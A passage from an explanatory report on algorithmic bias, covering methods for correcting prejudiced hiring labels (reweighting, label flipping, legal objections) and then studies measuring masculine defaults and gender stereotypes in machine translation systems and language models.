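With $n = 0.1$ and $v = 0.45$, the values that led the earlier model to reject all women, this holds unless women make up nearly 99% of the data. If they make up less than 44%, it holds however prejudiced the committee is, provided it accepts at least some deserving women. With $n = 0.4$, that 44% limit falls to 17%. The data must include enough accurately labelled men that rejecting everyone would fit the labels worse.

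The proof also requires equal shares of promising men and women, equal noise in both groups, unlimited data, and a model that can tell the groups apart. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) gives a later proof of the result. In practice, I would most doubt the condition that the prejudice is unrelated to the women's features. If the committee was especially hard on women with career breaks, the women it accepted are not a fair sample, and the constraint could lead the model to penalize applicants with career breaks.

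Equalized odds, a stricter constraint that also requires equal rates of wrongful acceptance, rules out the best rule here. That rule accepts the 40 qualified women whom the committee rejected, but they count as wrongful acceptances in the file. The rule therefore appears to accept 29% of undeserving women and no undeserving men.

Blum and Stangl also prove that giving accepted women more weight recovers the best rule if wrong labels are the only problem. In the committee example, their weight is 2.33, the ratio of Jiang and Nachum's 0.70 to 0.30. But reweighting can fail if some applications are also missing. Suppose 100 of 400 women deserve acceptance and the committee wrongly rejects 50 of them. If the company has lost the files of 200 undeserving women, 50 of the remaining 200 women, or 25%, have positive labels. If 25% of men were also accepted, the two rates match and reweighting has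 no effect, although half of the deserving women have the wrong label. The equal-opportunity constraint still works in this case.

These proofs show how to recover the right yes-or-no decision, but not the right score. With a weight of 2.33, a qualified woman's predicted chance is 78%, so a 50% cut-off accepts her, but she still ranks below every qualified man.

### Finding and flipping wrong labels

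The most direct repair is to find the wrong labels and change them. Kamiran and Calders called a version of this "massaging" the data. *FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) describes a method developed at Amazon. It trains a model only on men, applies it to women, and changes a woman's label from "reject" to "accept" if the model accepts her. An optional step does the reverse, training on women and changing some accepted men to "reject".

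If résumés show who is qualified, the model trained on men accepts every qualified applicant, so the first step corrects the labels of exactly the 40 women whom the committee wrongly rejected. This is harder with real résumés, because a model that has seen only men's careers may misjudge experience that is common among women and rare among men. If the committee had been too lenient with men, the method would apply the same lenient standard to women, as Sengamedu and Pham intend.

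The FairLabel paper tested its method on artificial data with deliberately flipped labels. According to the abstract, the method's corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a simpler method that trained on everyone. However, the body of the paper equates this figure with the true positive rate, which would make it the share of wrong labels that the method repaired. The difference matters because a method can repair most wrong labels while wrongly flipping many correct ones. FairLabel did wrongly flip more labels than the simpler method.

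On real data, nobody knew which labels were wrong, so Sengamedu and Pham could measure only the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions. In the Adult data, correction raised the ratio from 0.31 to 0.67, still below the four-fifths threshold. In a dataset on reoffending, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 1.16, overshooting parity.

Repairing more labels doesn't necessarily make a model fairer. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, altered labels in nine datasets according to group and compared six methods of restoring them. The method that came closest to the original labels produced models barely different from those trained on the biased ones. One possible reason is that most labels were already right, so a method that changes very few of them can closely match the originals while leaving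 the bias in place.

Another method grouped similar examples and gave all the examples in a group the same label. It reduced unfairness the most but made the models less accurate. The method that best balanced fairness and accuracy changed a doubtful label only when two very different models predicted the same new one. The researchers had chosen some of the "protected" groups arbitrarily, so the methods might rank differently when the discrimination is real. *GFLC* (2025) proposes a graph-based method and cites others that take fairness into account when correcting labels, but any method still needs a way to tell which labels are wrong.

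### Collecting more labels

Collecting additional biased labels made matters worse in the census experiment by Li and colleagues. They found the same with 1,471 tweets that 170 paid annotators had labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, they kept only the label from the annotator most biased against African American English, then trained a model on a growing share of these labels.

The model was more accurate on tweets in African American English than on other tweets when measured against the biased labels, and this gap shrank towards zero as the data grew. Measured against the tweets' original labels, it was less accurate on African American English, and the gap widened as the data grew.

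This was deliberately a worst case, since few developers would rely on the most biased annotator for every tweet. The original labels used for comparison may also have been biased, because they came from the smaller collection in which Sap and colleagues had found signs of bias against the dialect.

### Every correction assumes a kind of bias

The main objection to all these repairs is that the same file can result from different kinds of prejudice, or from none. Blum and Stangl themselves warn that the right weights depend on the exact form of the bias. Four accounts fit the committee's file equally well.

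| What the committee did | Men who deserved acceptance | Women who deserved acceptance | What restores these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected 40 qualified women | 50% | 50% | Raising the women's rate, as Jiang and Nachum do |
| Judged everyone correctly | 50% | 30% | Leaving the labels alone |
| Accepted 200 unqualified men | 30% | 30% | Lowering the men's rate |
| Gave about 33 places to men that women deserved | 46.7% | 46.7% | The weights of Kamiran and Calders |

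The last row shows when the original reweighting formula is right. The formula keeps the total number of acceptances fixed, so it suits a school or company that had a fixed number of places and gave some of them to the wrong people.

One reply is that a developer who leaves the labels alone also makes an assumption, namely that the second row is true. If there is independent evidence that the committee was prejudiced, as there was at St George's, that row may be the least plausible, and an imperfect correction could be better than none.

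A better reply is to find out which row is true. The company could ask a careful panel to judge 50 of the 140 rejected women again without seeing their names. The panel should find about 14 qualified women if the first row is correct and none if the second is. Judging some of the accepted men again would test the third. Sengamedu and Pham doubt that this is practical, because companies may no longer have the details behind old decisions and new experts may have the same biases. That is a serious problem for a file from ten years ago but much less of one for last year's applications. Even a small sample would be more informative than another fairness measure calculated from the old labels.

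### Legal objections

Jiang and Nachum warn that a court could treat altering labels as training on falsified data, citing a 2016 article by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst. They present reweighting as safer because it leaves every recorded decision unchanged.

The distinction between weighting examples and changing their labels may matter less than it seems. Under the paper's own theorem, training with the weights is equivalent to training on different labels, so a court that cared about the effect would have little reason to prefer either method. A company that changes labels could also reply that correcting a mistake isn't falsification, especially if it keeps the original file and records the reason for each change. That reply is stronger if a panel has reviewed the individual applicants than if the company has used a formula to estimate which ones the committee wronged.

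Another objection is that all of these repairs use group membership. The developer must know who is a woman, and in Blum and Stangl's proof, the model can also treat men and women differently when it makes decisions. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex.

The usual way around this is to use group membership only during training. The finished model then applies one formula to everyone and never receives the applicant's sex. Someone could still object that the developer chose the formula with sex in mind. Jiang and Nachum tested such models. In the reoffending data, the error rate was 43%, compared with 35% for a model that received group membership, and the remaining violation of demographic parity was also larger. Ionescu and colleagues add that doctors often remove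 race from clinical models, and that the effects of reweighting may then be harder to predict because the model has to rely on proxies.

Replacing the label avoids both objections. The healthcare researchers didn't alter any patient's record, and neither their new models nor the original algorithm used race.

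## Why do translation systems turn a neutral sentence into "he" or "she"?

Replacing cost with illness worked because the hospital's records contained a measure closer to the target. A translation system often has no such evidence, because the original sentence may not reveal whether a person is a man or a woman. The Turkish "o bir doktor" and the Hungarian "ő egy orvos" both mean that someone is a doctor. "O" and "ő" can each mean "he" or "she", so a system that chooses either English pronoun adds information the original doesn't contain.

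The same problem arises in translation from English. In Italian, "My doctor is tired" becomes "Il mio dottore è stanco" for a man and "La mia dottoressa è stanca" for a woman, a difference of four words out of five. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as making implicit information explicit.

A human translator can look for clues to a person's gender elsewhere in the document or ask the author. *Machine Translation Weekly 11* (2019) explains that translation systems usually worked on one sentence at a time, so they couldn't use a clue in the previous sentence. Newer systems can read longer passages, but some passages contain no clue, and a system may fail to use the clues it has. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated "farmer" into Italian as the masculine "il contadino", although the English sentence referred to the farmer as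 "she".

### How 70% becomes 100%

A translation system learns from sentences paired with human translations. Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples from the web, according to *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018). The human translation is the label, so training makes the translator's word choices more probable, including "he" or "she".

These labels can all be correct. Someone who translated "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" may have known from the previous page that the doctor was a man. But if the system receives only the sentence, it finds "he" as the label for some copies and "she" for others, with nothing to explain the difference. Suppose 70% of the translations say "he". If the system gives "he" a probability of $p$, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

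$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = 0.7$, so the system learns the translators' proportions accurately. The distortion comes when it produces a translation. Systems normally choose the most likely translation, and "he" is always the more likely pronoun here, so the system uses "he" 100% of the time instead of 70%. A cut-off can magnify prejudice in hiring in the same way.

As with the photographs of health workers, always choosing the more likely answer produces the fewest errors. Suppose a system translates 100 such sentences, 70 about men and 30 about women.

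| Rule | Men called "she" | Women called "he" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the likelier pronoun | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30 |
| Choose "he" 70% of the time | 21 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 42 |
| Choose "he" half the time | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 |

Under the first rule, all 30 errors affect women. Reproducing the translators' proportions splits the errors evenly between men and women but produces 12 more.

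The effect can also make a whole set of translations more lopsided than the training data. Suppose a system learns ten equally common job titles. For nine of them, 70% of the training translations say "he", and for the tenth, 30% do. "He" then appears in 66% of the training translations but in 90% of the system's output, because the system always uses "she" for the tenth job. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites similar findings for image-labelling models, which were more gender-biased than their training data.

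When two pronouns are almost equally likely, a trivial change to the source sentence can reverse the choice. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) found that small changes to a Hungarian sentence, such as a capital letter at the start or a missing article, could change the pronoun Google Translate chose.

### Early studies

Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford, drew attention to the problem after Spanish newspapers interviewed her in Madrid. When she ran the interviews through Google Translate, it repeatedly referred to her as "he". Schiebinger (2014) called this a "male default" in *Scientific research must take gender into account*. Researchers now often say "masculine default", meaning a system's tendency to choose masculine forms when the source doesn't specify gender, and sometimes when it does. Schiebinger attributed the problem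 to masculine pronouns outnumbering feminine ones on the web. She noted that the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns in American books had fallen from a peak of 4:1 in the 1960s to about 2:1.

In 2012 Schiebinger presented the problem to Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop. They listened for about 20 minutes, then said, "We can fix that!" In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2025) reviewed more than 100 later studies and concluded that there is no simple technical solution.

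In the case study *Machine Translation*, Schiebinger argues that balancing the pronouns in the training data would just make systems get the gender of both women and men wrong at random. In the last row of the table, choosing "he" half the time halves the number of errors for women but raises the total from 30 to 50. She concludes that a system has to work out the gender of each person in the text.

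Two studies then showed that ordinary text contains gender associations even without translators' choices. Both used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, and subtracting one word's numbers from another's can capture a relationship. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen".

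Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, in a word embedding trained on Google News articles. They used the embedding to generate 150 analogies for "he" and "she" and asked ten people to judge each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least five people saw a stereotype, such as "surgeon" for "he" and "nurse" for "she". How strongly the embedding associated an occupation with "she" rather than "he" also correlated with how people judged the occupation's gender stereotype (0.51).

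The researchers warn that word counts alone can be misleading. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers often leave out what they expect readers to assume. Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that most nurses are men. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "female" because it learned from all the contexts in which the words appeared.

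Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), tested an embedding trained on about 840 billion words from the web. They measured how much closer it placed each of 50 occupations to female words than to male words. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in US employment figures. The embedding also contained associations that don't describe the workforce, such as a link between African American names and unpleasant words.

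These studies suggest that text can contain quite accurate information about how many women do a job. An embedding can represent an occupation as slightly or strongly female, but a translation system that picks one pronoun loses this distinction. The studies examined embeddings, not translations, so they don't prove what caused Google's choices.

### Google Translate and US employment

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested Google Translate. They put 1,019 job titles from US employment statistics into sentences such as "ő egy [job]" in 12 languages that don't mark gender in such sentences, and translated these into English in April 2018. The translations used "he" 58.9% of the time and "she" 11.8%. The rest had a neutral pronoun or none that the researchers could identify. Women's average share of the jobs was 35.9%.

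The 11.8% figure includes translations without a gendered pronoun, so comparing it with women's 35.9% share of the jobs exaggerates the gap. Among translations with "he" or "she", about 17% had "she", which is still less than half of women's share.

Prates and colleagues report no correlation between women's employment and the pronouns in Google's translations, but their results for different fields suggest one.

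| Field | Women's share of US workers | "She" | "He" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87% | 25% | 44% |
| Education, training and library | 73% | 23% | 53% |
| Office and administrative support | 72% | 11% | 59% |
| Management | 40% | 11% | 67% |
| Computer and mathematical | 26% | 4% | 66% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16% | 2% | 73% |
| Construction and extraction | 3% | 9% | 62% |

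"She" generally appeared more often in fields with more women, although construction was an exception. But "he" was more common than "she" in every field, even healthcare support, where nearly nine in ten workers are women. The output seems to partly reflect who does which job, but with a strong general bias toward "he".

The source language also mattered. For the same jobs, "she" appeared in 34% of translations from Hungarian, 3% from Turkish and none from Japanese. Among the Hungarian translations with a gendered pronoun, 37% had "she", which is close to women's average share of the jobs. If the associations of English job titles were the only cause, the source language should have made little difference. The training data for each pair of languages may have differed, but the researchers didn't have access to that data.

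### Grammar, numbers of men and stereotypes

Prates and colleagues concluded that the preference for "he" still lacked a clear explanation. At least three features of the training data could produce it, and a single translation such as "he is a doctor" can't show which one did.

Some languages use masculine forms for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. The Spanish "los médicos" can mean male doctors or doctors of both sexes. A translator who follows this convention isn't assuming that the doctors are men, but a system trained on the translation may learn to prefer the masculine and then use it for a woman. English has a weaker version of this convention, the older use of "he" for anyone.

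Developers could test for this by reading a sample of the training translations and counting how many masculine forms refer to known men. If most refer to mixed groups or unspecified people, grammar is an important cause. People without access to the data could compare how the system translates sentences about groups and sentences about one particular person. A system that had learned the convention precisely would use the masculine more often for groups.

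A second possible cause is that the texts mention more men than women. To isolate it, a researcher could translate sentences with invented job titles into English. An invented title has no stereotype, and English grammar doesn't require "he", so if the system still used "he" more often than "she", the cause would probably be that the texts mention more men.

Manna and colleagues use a related test for translation from English into Italian. They replace "he" and "she" with "they" in sentences about people at work, then record whether the Italian job titles are masculine or feminine. This measures which gender a system defaults to when the sentence doesn't indicate one. But Italian grammar conventionally uses the masculine for people whose gender is unknown, so the test can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the number of men.

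Stereotypes are easier to detect, because a researcher can keep the sentence the same and change only the job. A general surplus of men pushes every job towards "he", so it can't explain why Google Translate made doctors male and nurses female. But real differences in employment could explain this equally well. A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by looking at jobs whose public image doesn't match the people who do them.

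In April 2020, Farkas and Németh translated gender-neutral Hungarian sentences containing 742 job titles into English, and 79% came out with "he". They counted a pronoun as wrong if it didn't match the gender of most workers in that job, according to Hungarian census figures. Google Translate used "he" for 67% of the jobs done mostly by women and "she" for only 14% of those done mostly by men.

They also had a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarians rate 100 of the jobs as masculine or feminine, with about 200 people rating each job. Google's pronouns differed from the census for 30% of these jobs but from public opinion for only 20%. The system therefore matched public perceptions of the jobs more closely than it matched the census. Only a fifth of the respondents said they had based their ratings on the numbers of men and women in each job.

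Stereotypes don't fully explain this, though. In 17 of the 20 disagreements with public opinion, the system wrote "he" for a job that people considered feminine. If it had only copied stereotypes imperfectly, we would expect more errors in the other direction. Adding an adjective also made "he" more common. The share of translations with "she" fell from 21% to 16% when the sentence described a "good" worker and to 9% for a "very bad" one, and almost no job changed from "he" to "she". Since praise and criticism both had this effect, a general preference for "he" explains it better than a stereotype about competence.

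If texts mention men more often than women, a translation system can write "he" for a mostly female job even without a stereotype. For example, if texts mention each man in a job twice as often as each woman, "she" is the likelier pronoun only when more than two-thirds of the workers are women. In a job that is 60% female, there would be 80 mentions of men for every 60 of women, so a system that picks the likelier pronoun would always write "he". About 73% of Hungarian statisticians are women, but Google Translate still wrote "he", so in that case texts must have mentioned each man more than twice as often as each woman, or a stereotype must have contributed.

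### Translating by way of English

A system can also lose a gender that the original specifies. The German "die Historikerin" means a female historian, and Spanish has an equivalent, "la historiadora". But a system may translate the German into English first, because it has more translated examples pairing English with each language than pairing German with Spanish. "Die Historikerin" then becomes "the historian". The English would be the same for a male historian, so the second step may produce the masculine "el historiador".

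Google confirmed to Kayser-Bril that it used this method, which it calls "bridging". He reported this in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated systems. He had Google translate 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Of the 440 translations, 182 (41%) were wrong, and most of the errors turned a woman into a man. For example, the German "die Präsidentin", a female president, became "il presidente" in Italian. The guess could also follow a stereotype, as when the German "der Krankenpfleger", a male nurse, became the French "l'infirmière", a female nurse.

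The total is close to what bridging would produce. The 440 translations cover a masculine and a feminine version of each occupation for each of the 20 ordered pairs of languages. If English removed gender completely and every language had separate masculine and feminine forms, the two versions would always get the same translation, so at least 220 would be wrong. The real figure was lower partly because some words, such as the Italian "l'insegnante" for a teacher, cover both sexes. Some translations also kept the gender. Those for shop assistants were correct in 33 of 40 cases, perhaps because English has the word "saleswoman".

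One of Kayser-Bril's examples is less clearly an error. Google translated a German phrase for "four male and female historians" into Spanish as "cuatro historiadores", which he reads as four male historians. By convention, the Spanish phrase can also mean a mixed group. The translation drops the explicit mention of women, but unlike "il presidente", it doesn't present them as men.

He tested isolated words and phrases, and Google sometimes did better when nearby words were feminine. The errors were also inconsistent, which he takes as a sign that they can be fixed. Google translated the Polish "kierowniczka" (female director) correctly into all four other languages but made the French "la cheffe" (female boss) masculine.

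### Should pronouns match real employment?

Prates and colleagues assume that a translation system may reflect the inequality in society but shouldn't exaggerate it. Farkas and Németh agree, and they reject an equal split between "he" and "she" as the standard because most occupations don't have equal numbers of men and women. If nine in ten carpenters are men, a system that called half of them "she" would be wrong more often than one that called them all "he".

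Employment figures also make it possible to distinguish bias in the system from inequality in the labour market. A system might write "he is an engineer" because most engineers are men, but that reasoning can't explain why it writes "he" for statisticians in Hungary, where men are not the majority in that occupation.

But it isn't obvious which country's figures to use. The person in a Hungarian sentence may well work in Hungary, while much of the English training text may describe workers elsewhere. Google's pronoun didn't match the gender of most workers for 35% of the jobs according to Hungarian figures and 44% of the job categories according to US figures.

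A more serious problem is that a system which always gives the same answer can't match a proportion. Farkas and Németh therefore compare it with the best system of that kind, which always chooses the majority's pronoun. Their measure of bias is

$$B = \frac{E_t - E_o}{E_o}$$

where $E_t$ is the percentage of workers whom the system's pronoun doesn't fit and $E_o$ is the percentage whom the majority's pronoun doesn't fit. For a job that is 60% female, "he" gives a score of $(60-40)/40 = 0.5$, and "she" gives zero. The measure therefore counts a system as unbiased if it calls every worker in that job "she", although 40% are men. If every occupation were 51% male, a system could write "he" in every sentence and still get a perfect score.

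An accurate association can also do harm. *Biased bots* (2017), Princeton University's announcement of the study by Caliskan and colleagues, notes that 77% of American programmers were men but warns that reproducing such facts in translations can have sexist effects. Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning*, a Stanford case study, points out that each time a system calls a woman "he", it adds another masculine pronoun to the web, where later systems may learn from it. The case study also asks whether training data should represent the world as it is or a world with social equality, and who should decide.

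Employment figures seem useful for detecting amplification but a poor standard for judging whether a translation is correct. They describe a workforce, while a sentence usually refers to a particular person, and an engineer may be a woman even though most engineers are men. If the original leaves the person's gender open, the most accurate translation does too. Prates and colleagues consider this a valid aim for languages that allow it, such as English, where a system could write "they". In Italian, a system has to choose between "dottore" and "dottoressa", and employment figures can't show which is right for the person in the sentence.

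## How is gender bias in translation measured, and how do recent systems score?

Researchers test translation systems for gender bias in two ways. In the first, the original sentence shows whether a person is a man or a woman, so a translation with the other gender is wrong. In the second, the original leaves the gender open. For example, "the actor" can become "l'acteur" or "l'actrice" in French, and neither is an error. Only the pattern over many such sentences can reveal a bias, for example if a system chooses "l'acteur" 95 times out of 100.

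### Sentences that state the gender

The best-known test of the first kind is WinoMT. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky et al., 2019) introduced it to test translation from English into eight languages. One of its sentences is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." A librarian can be a man or a woman, but "she" refers to the librarian here, so the correct Italian is "la bibliotecaria". WinoMT also contains the same sentence with "he", which calls for "il bibliotecario". Systems don't always follow the pronoun. In March 2025, ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" for a male housekeeper, although the English sentence referred to him as "he".

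According to *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), WinoMT has 1,826 sentences about men, 1,822 about women and 240 neutral ones. The pronoun matches the stereotype for the job in 1,584 sentences and contradicts it in another 1,584. A program scores each translation by finding the word that corresponds to the job title, working out its grammatical gender from its form, and comparing this with the English pronoun.

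Stanovsky and colleagues took their sentences from two older tests of whether programs can tell whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) recounts that those programs did much better when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype for the job, which suggested that they relied on associations between pronouns and jobs instead of the sentence's meaning. Stanovsky and colleagues found that translation systems were prone to the same bias in all their experiments. They warned that the sentences are artificial, and that a developer could easily tune a system to do well on them without improving it elsewhere.

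### Does the system follow the pronoun?

A system can get many WinoMT sentences right without using the pronoun. For example, a system that always makes librarians female gets the gender right whenever the librarian is "she". Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore proposed a stricter test, which pairs sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counts a pair as correct only if the system gets both right.

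| How a system chooses the gender | Single sentences correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 0% |
| Always the stereotype for the job | 50% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 25% |
| Always the gender of the pronoun | 100% | 100% |

In 2026 Manna and colleagues used the test to evaluate English-to-Italian translation by three language models of the same size. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including translated sentences. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses, here for translation tasks. The researchers also measured each model's default gender, using the sentences with "they". The table also includes mBART, an older translation model from the 2025 study.

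| Model | All sentences correct | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Pairs correct | Masculine when the English has "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | Not measured |

TowerInstruct's overall score of 58.6% is lower than the average of its scores for men and women because it includes the 240 neutral sentences. The figures add up only if all 240 count as errors. Without them, TowerInstruct would be right about 62% of the time.

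Its score on pairs is much lower, at 36.7%. Llama 2 and TowerBase do worse on pairs than a system that picks a gender at random, because they tend to give a job the same gender whatever the pronoun. The researchers also report each model's accuracy separately for pronouns that matched the stereotype and pronouns that contradicted it, so we can work out what happened in the remaining pairs.

| Pairs in which the model was right | Llama 2 | TowerInstruct |
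|---|---|---|
| Both times | 13% | 37% |
| Only when the pronoun matched the stereotype | 52% | 39% |
| Only when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype | 27% | 13% |
| Neither time | 8% | 11% |

We would expect the second row from a system that follows stereotypes. For Llama 2, the masculine default explains most of the odd result in the third row. A model that always translates "housekeeper" as masculine is right only when the sentence contradicts the stereotype.

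The default also makes some stereotypes easier to override than others. Of the pairs Llama 2 got right, 73% were about jobs associated with women. It could often use the masculine form for such a job, such as librarian, when the sentence said "he", but it rarely produced both forms of a job associated with men. It never translated "mechanic" as the feminine "la meccanica". TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between the two kinds of job.

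### What instruction tuning changed

The further training that produced TowerBase improved the model's translations in general but not its handling of gender. Instruction tuning, which produced TowerInstruct, then raised accuracy for women by 29 percentage points and lowered it for men by about 5. A model that simply used more feminine forms, regardless of the pronoun, would lose about as much accuracy for men as it gained for women. The share of correct pairs also tripled, so TowerInstruct must be using the pronoun more often. Manna and colleagues' description of the change as a redistribution therefore seems too pessimistic.

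To find out how, the researchers looked at the models' attention weights, which control how much each earlier word contributes when a model produces the next one. In one part of the network, the average weight on "she" while the model was producing the job title was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before instruction tuning, although the translations improved only afterwards. One interpretation is that TowerBase already processed the pronoun but didn't use it to determine the gender. The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers measured the weights only in pairs that the models had translated correctly. They also don't know which part of the instruction tuning made the difference.

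### Errors in the scoring, and the age of the models

The scoring program makes mistakes too. It found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. Sometimes the model had left the person out or produced nonsense, and sometimes the program had matched the wrong words or failed to recognize a form. The accuracy scores count all these cases as errors, so they may be too low. The measure of the masculine default excludes them, so TowerInstruct's 75.2% is the masculine share of only those translations whose gender the program recognized. The researchers say their main conclusions would hold even if every unrecognized translation were correct. *ConGA* (2026), which had people annotate the translations, also found that language models default to the masculine when translating from English into Italian.

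A bigger limitation is that the models are small and old. Each has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Llama 2 dates from 2023. TowerInstruct was good for its size and matched GPT-4 on several translation tests in 2024, but we can't assume its scores apply to the leading systems of 2026. ChatGPT's mistakes in 2025 show that larger models could still ignore a pronoun, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often they did.

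### Sentences that leave the gender open

For the second kind of test, researchers need a standard to compare the pattern with. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, propose a measure they call GRAPE:

$$\text{GRAPE}_g = \frac{p_g - p_g^{\text{ref}}}{p_g^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of translations that use gender $g$, and $p_g^{\text{ref}}$ is the expected share. A score of 0 means the two are equal, and a score of 1 means the system uses that gender twice as often as expected. The expected share can be one half, for someone who thinks a system should treat the genders equally, or the real share of that gender in the job.

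In one study, six systems translated 9,805 short English texts, covering 436 occupations, into French and Greek. Google Translate made about 96% of the gendered job titles masculine in French and 98% in Greek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 94% and 96% masculine, and the most balanced system, a version of Meta's NLLB, made 83% and 79% masculine. In French, most of the systems used masculine forms nearly twice as often as employment figures would suggest. More than 90% of administrative and specialized secretaries in France were women in 2023, but most systems used masculine forms for them over 80% of the time.

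The researchers then grouped the jobs by how masculine or feminine each one seems to people. The table gives the share of masculine forms in French.

| Jobs that people see as | Google Translate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 98% | 98% |
| Neutral | 98% | 93% |
| Feminine | 55% | 39% |

The systems treated neutral jobs almost exactly like masculine ones, so feminine forms became common only for jobs strongly associated with women. Across all jobs, the translations matched stereotypes slightly better than they matched employment data. However, the stereotype ratings date from 1975, so this comparison can't show how well the systems match current stereotypes.

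Each occupation appeared in about 22 texts, including stories, news reports and conversations, but on average a system used the same gender every time for 293 of the 436 occupations. We would expect this from systems that always choose the more likely form.

How often systems choose masculine translations depends heavily on the target language. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM translate sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work", and checked the gender of every translation by hand. On average, 74% of the Spanish translations were masculine, 72% of the Greek and 67% of the German. In Dutch, most translations were neutral, because most Dutch job titles apply to both sexes.

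Adjectives also had some effect, but only for jobs done mostly by women. Describing a worker in one of these jobs as "pleasant" or "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. The other jobs were translated as masculine about nine times in ten, whatever the adjective.

### Newer systems, from Basque

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The researchers translated WinoMT into Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, so the test shows which gender a system chooses when the pronoun doesn't indicate one. They then had 15 systems translate the 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish, and 14 also translated them into French.

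All the systems preferred masculine forms. The researchers also calculated how closely the gender of each job title followed the numbers of men and women in that job in the Basque Country. A correlation of 1 would mean that the jobs had the same ranking and relative spacing on both measures, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
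| NLLB-200 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

A system can have a high correlation and still use too few feminine forms. If its rate of feminine forms for each job were exactly a third of women's share of that job, its correlation would be a perfect 1. GPT-5's higher correlation means that its translations reflect real differences between jobs better than Claude Sonnet 4's, but we can't tell from the table which system has the stronger masculine default.

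Housekeepers had the highest masculine score on the GRAPE measure, at 23.4 in Spanish. The score is this high partly because of the formula. Only 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are men, so a score of 23.4 means that about 85% of the translations were masculine. Some of the scores look unreliable. Men are 13.2% of cashiers, so the highest possible score for that job is 6.6, but the reported Spanish score is 6.9.

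Murillo and colleagues also tested translation into Basque, to see whether quality was worse when the Spanish or English sentence was about a woman. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The bias seems to affect mainly which gender a system chooses, rather than how well it translates sentences about women.

These were the newest models in the studies described here, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released others, which may behave differently. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. More reasoning wouldn't reveal the gender of a housekeeper in a Basque sentence, but it might make the model more likely to treat the gender as unknown.

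### Google Translate from Hungarian to Spanish

Rózsavári (2026), in *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, used Google Translate to translate short Hungarian sentences with the neutral pronoun "ő" into Spanish. Of 50 jobs and roles she considered traditionally male, Google Translate made 49 masculine, including minister, judge and writer. The exception was fashion designer. Of 24 jobs she considered traditionally female, it made 22 feminine. Five of the 24 Hungarian words already specified a woman, so the only evidence of a stereotype in this group is that 17 of the other 19 became feminine.

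She also tested 50 activities, and Google translated 34 of them with "él", the Spanish for "he". It used "he" for programming, negotiating and analysing, and "she" for sewing, cooking and doing yoga. Stereotypes don't explain all the results, since it also used "he" for sweeping, ironing and washing the dishes. It translated the Hungarian verb for doing the shopping with "he" and the one for browsing the shops with "she".

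Rózsavári chose the jobs and activities herself, so a different list would give different percentages. Still, the results show that Google Translate gave only one gendered version of sentences where it could have offered both, as it does for some languages. In one case it also removed information, translating a Hungarian phrase that mentions both judges and female judges as "los jueces", the ordinary masculine plural.

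### From genderless languages into English

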